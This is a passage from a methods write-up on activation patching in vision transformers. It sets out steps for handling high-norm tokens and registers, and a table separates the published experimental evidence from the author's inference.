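3. Run the main replacement without the flagged tokens of either run. Then replace the flagged tokens alone, as a separate patch set, copying flagged source tokens onto flagged target tokens. Draw the random controls from unflagged tokens.
4. If the model has trained registers, copy register 1 onto register 1, register 2 onto register 2 and so on, and report their effect separately from that of the patch tokens.
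5. Repeat the experiment on a version of the model with trained or test-time registers. If a background patch had an effect in the first experiment and has none in the second, the effect probably came from a high-norm token.

The procedure as a whole is an inference from these findings. Published work has tested parts of it.

| Step | What experiments have tested | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
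| Flagging by norm | Darcet and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues located high-norm tokens this way | That flags improve the reading of a replacement between two images |
| Comparing positions | Ngnawé and colleagues compared intact and damaged images in language-model layers | How often positions differ in image encoders |
| Separate patch set | Neo and colleagues and Schaumlöffel and colleagues inserted averages; Lu and colleagues masked the tokens | The effect of copying them from another image |
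| Registers by their own index | Parodi and colleagues exchanged registers between arbitrary images | The effect for image pairs that differ in one property, and of pairing different registers |
| Repeating with registers | Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy stays the same with a test-time register | Whether the results of replacements change |

For the last step, a test-time register has an advantage over a separately trained model because it keeps the weights of the network under study. A model trained with registers may differ in other ways. Parodi and colleagues set the class token to zero after every block in the small DINOv2. Segmentation performance, which relies on the patch tokens, fell by 37.1 points without registers and by 0.7 with them. The small DINOv2 has no high-norm patch tokens in either version, so if replacing the class token gives different results in the two models,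 the cause could be the changed relation between the class token and the patches.

Jiang and colleagues tested test-time registers mostly on two models and note that the added token is not fully equivalent to the high-norm tokens it replaces. Before copying anything, an experimenter would have to add a register to both the source and target runs, check that no patch token in either run exceeds the norm cut-off, and confirm that both runs still give their original answers.
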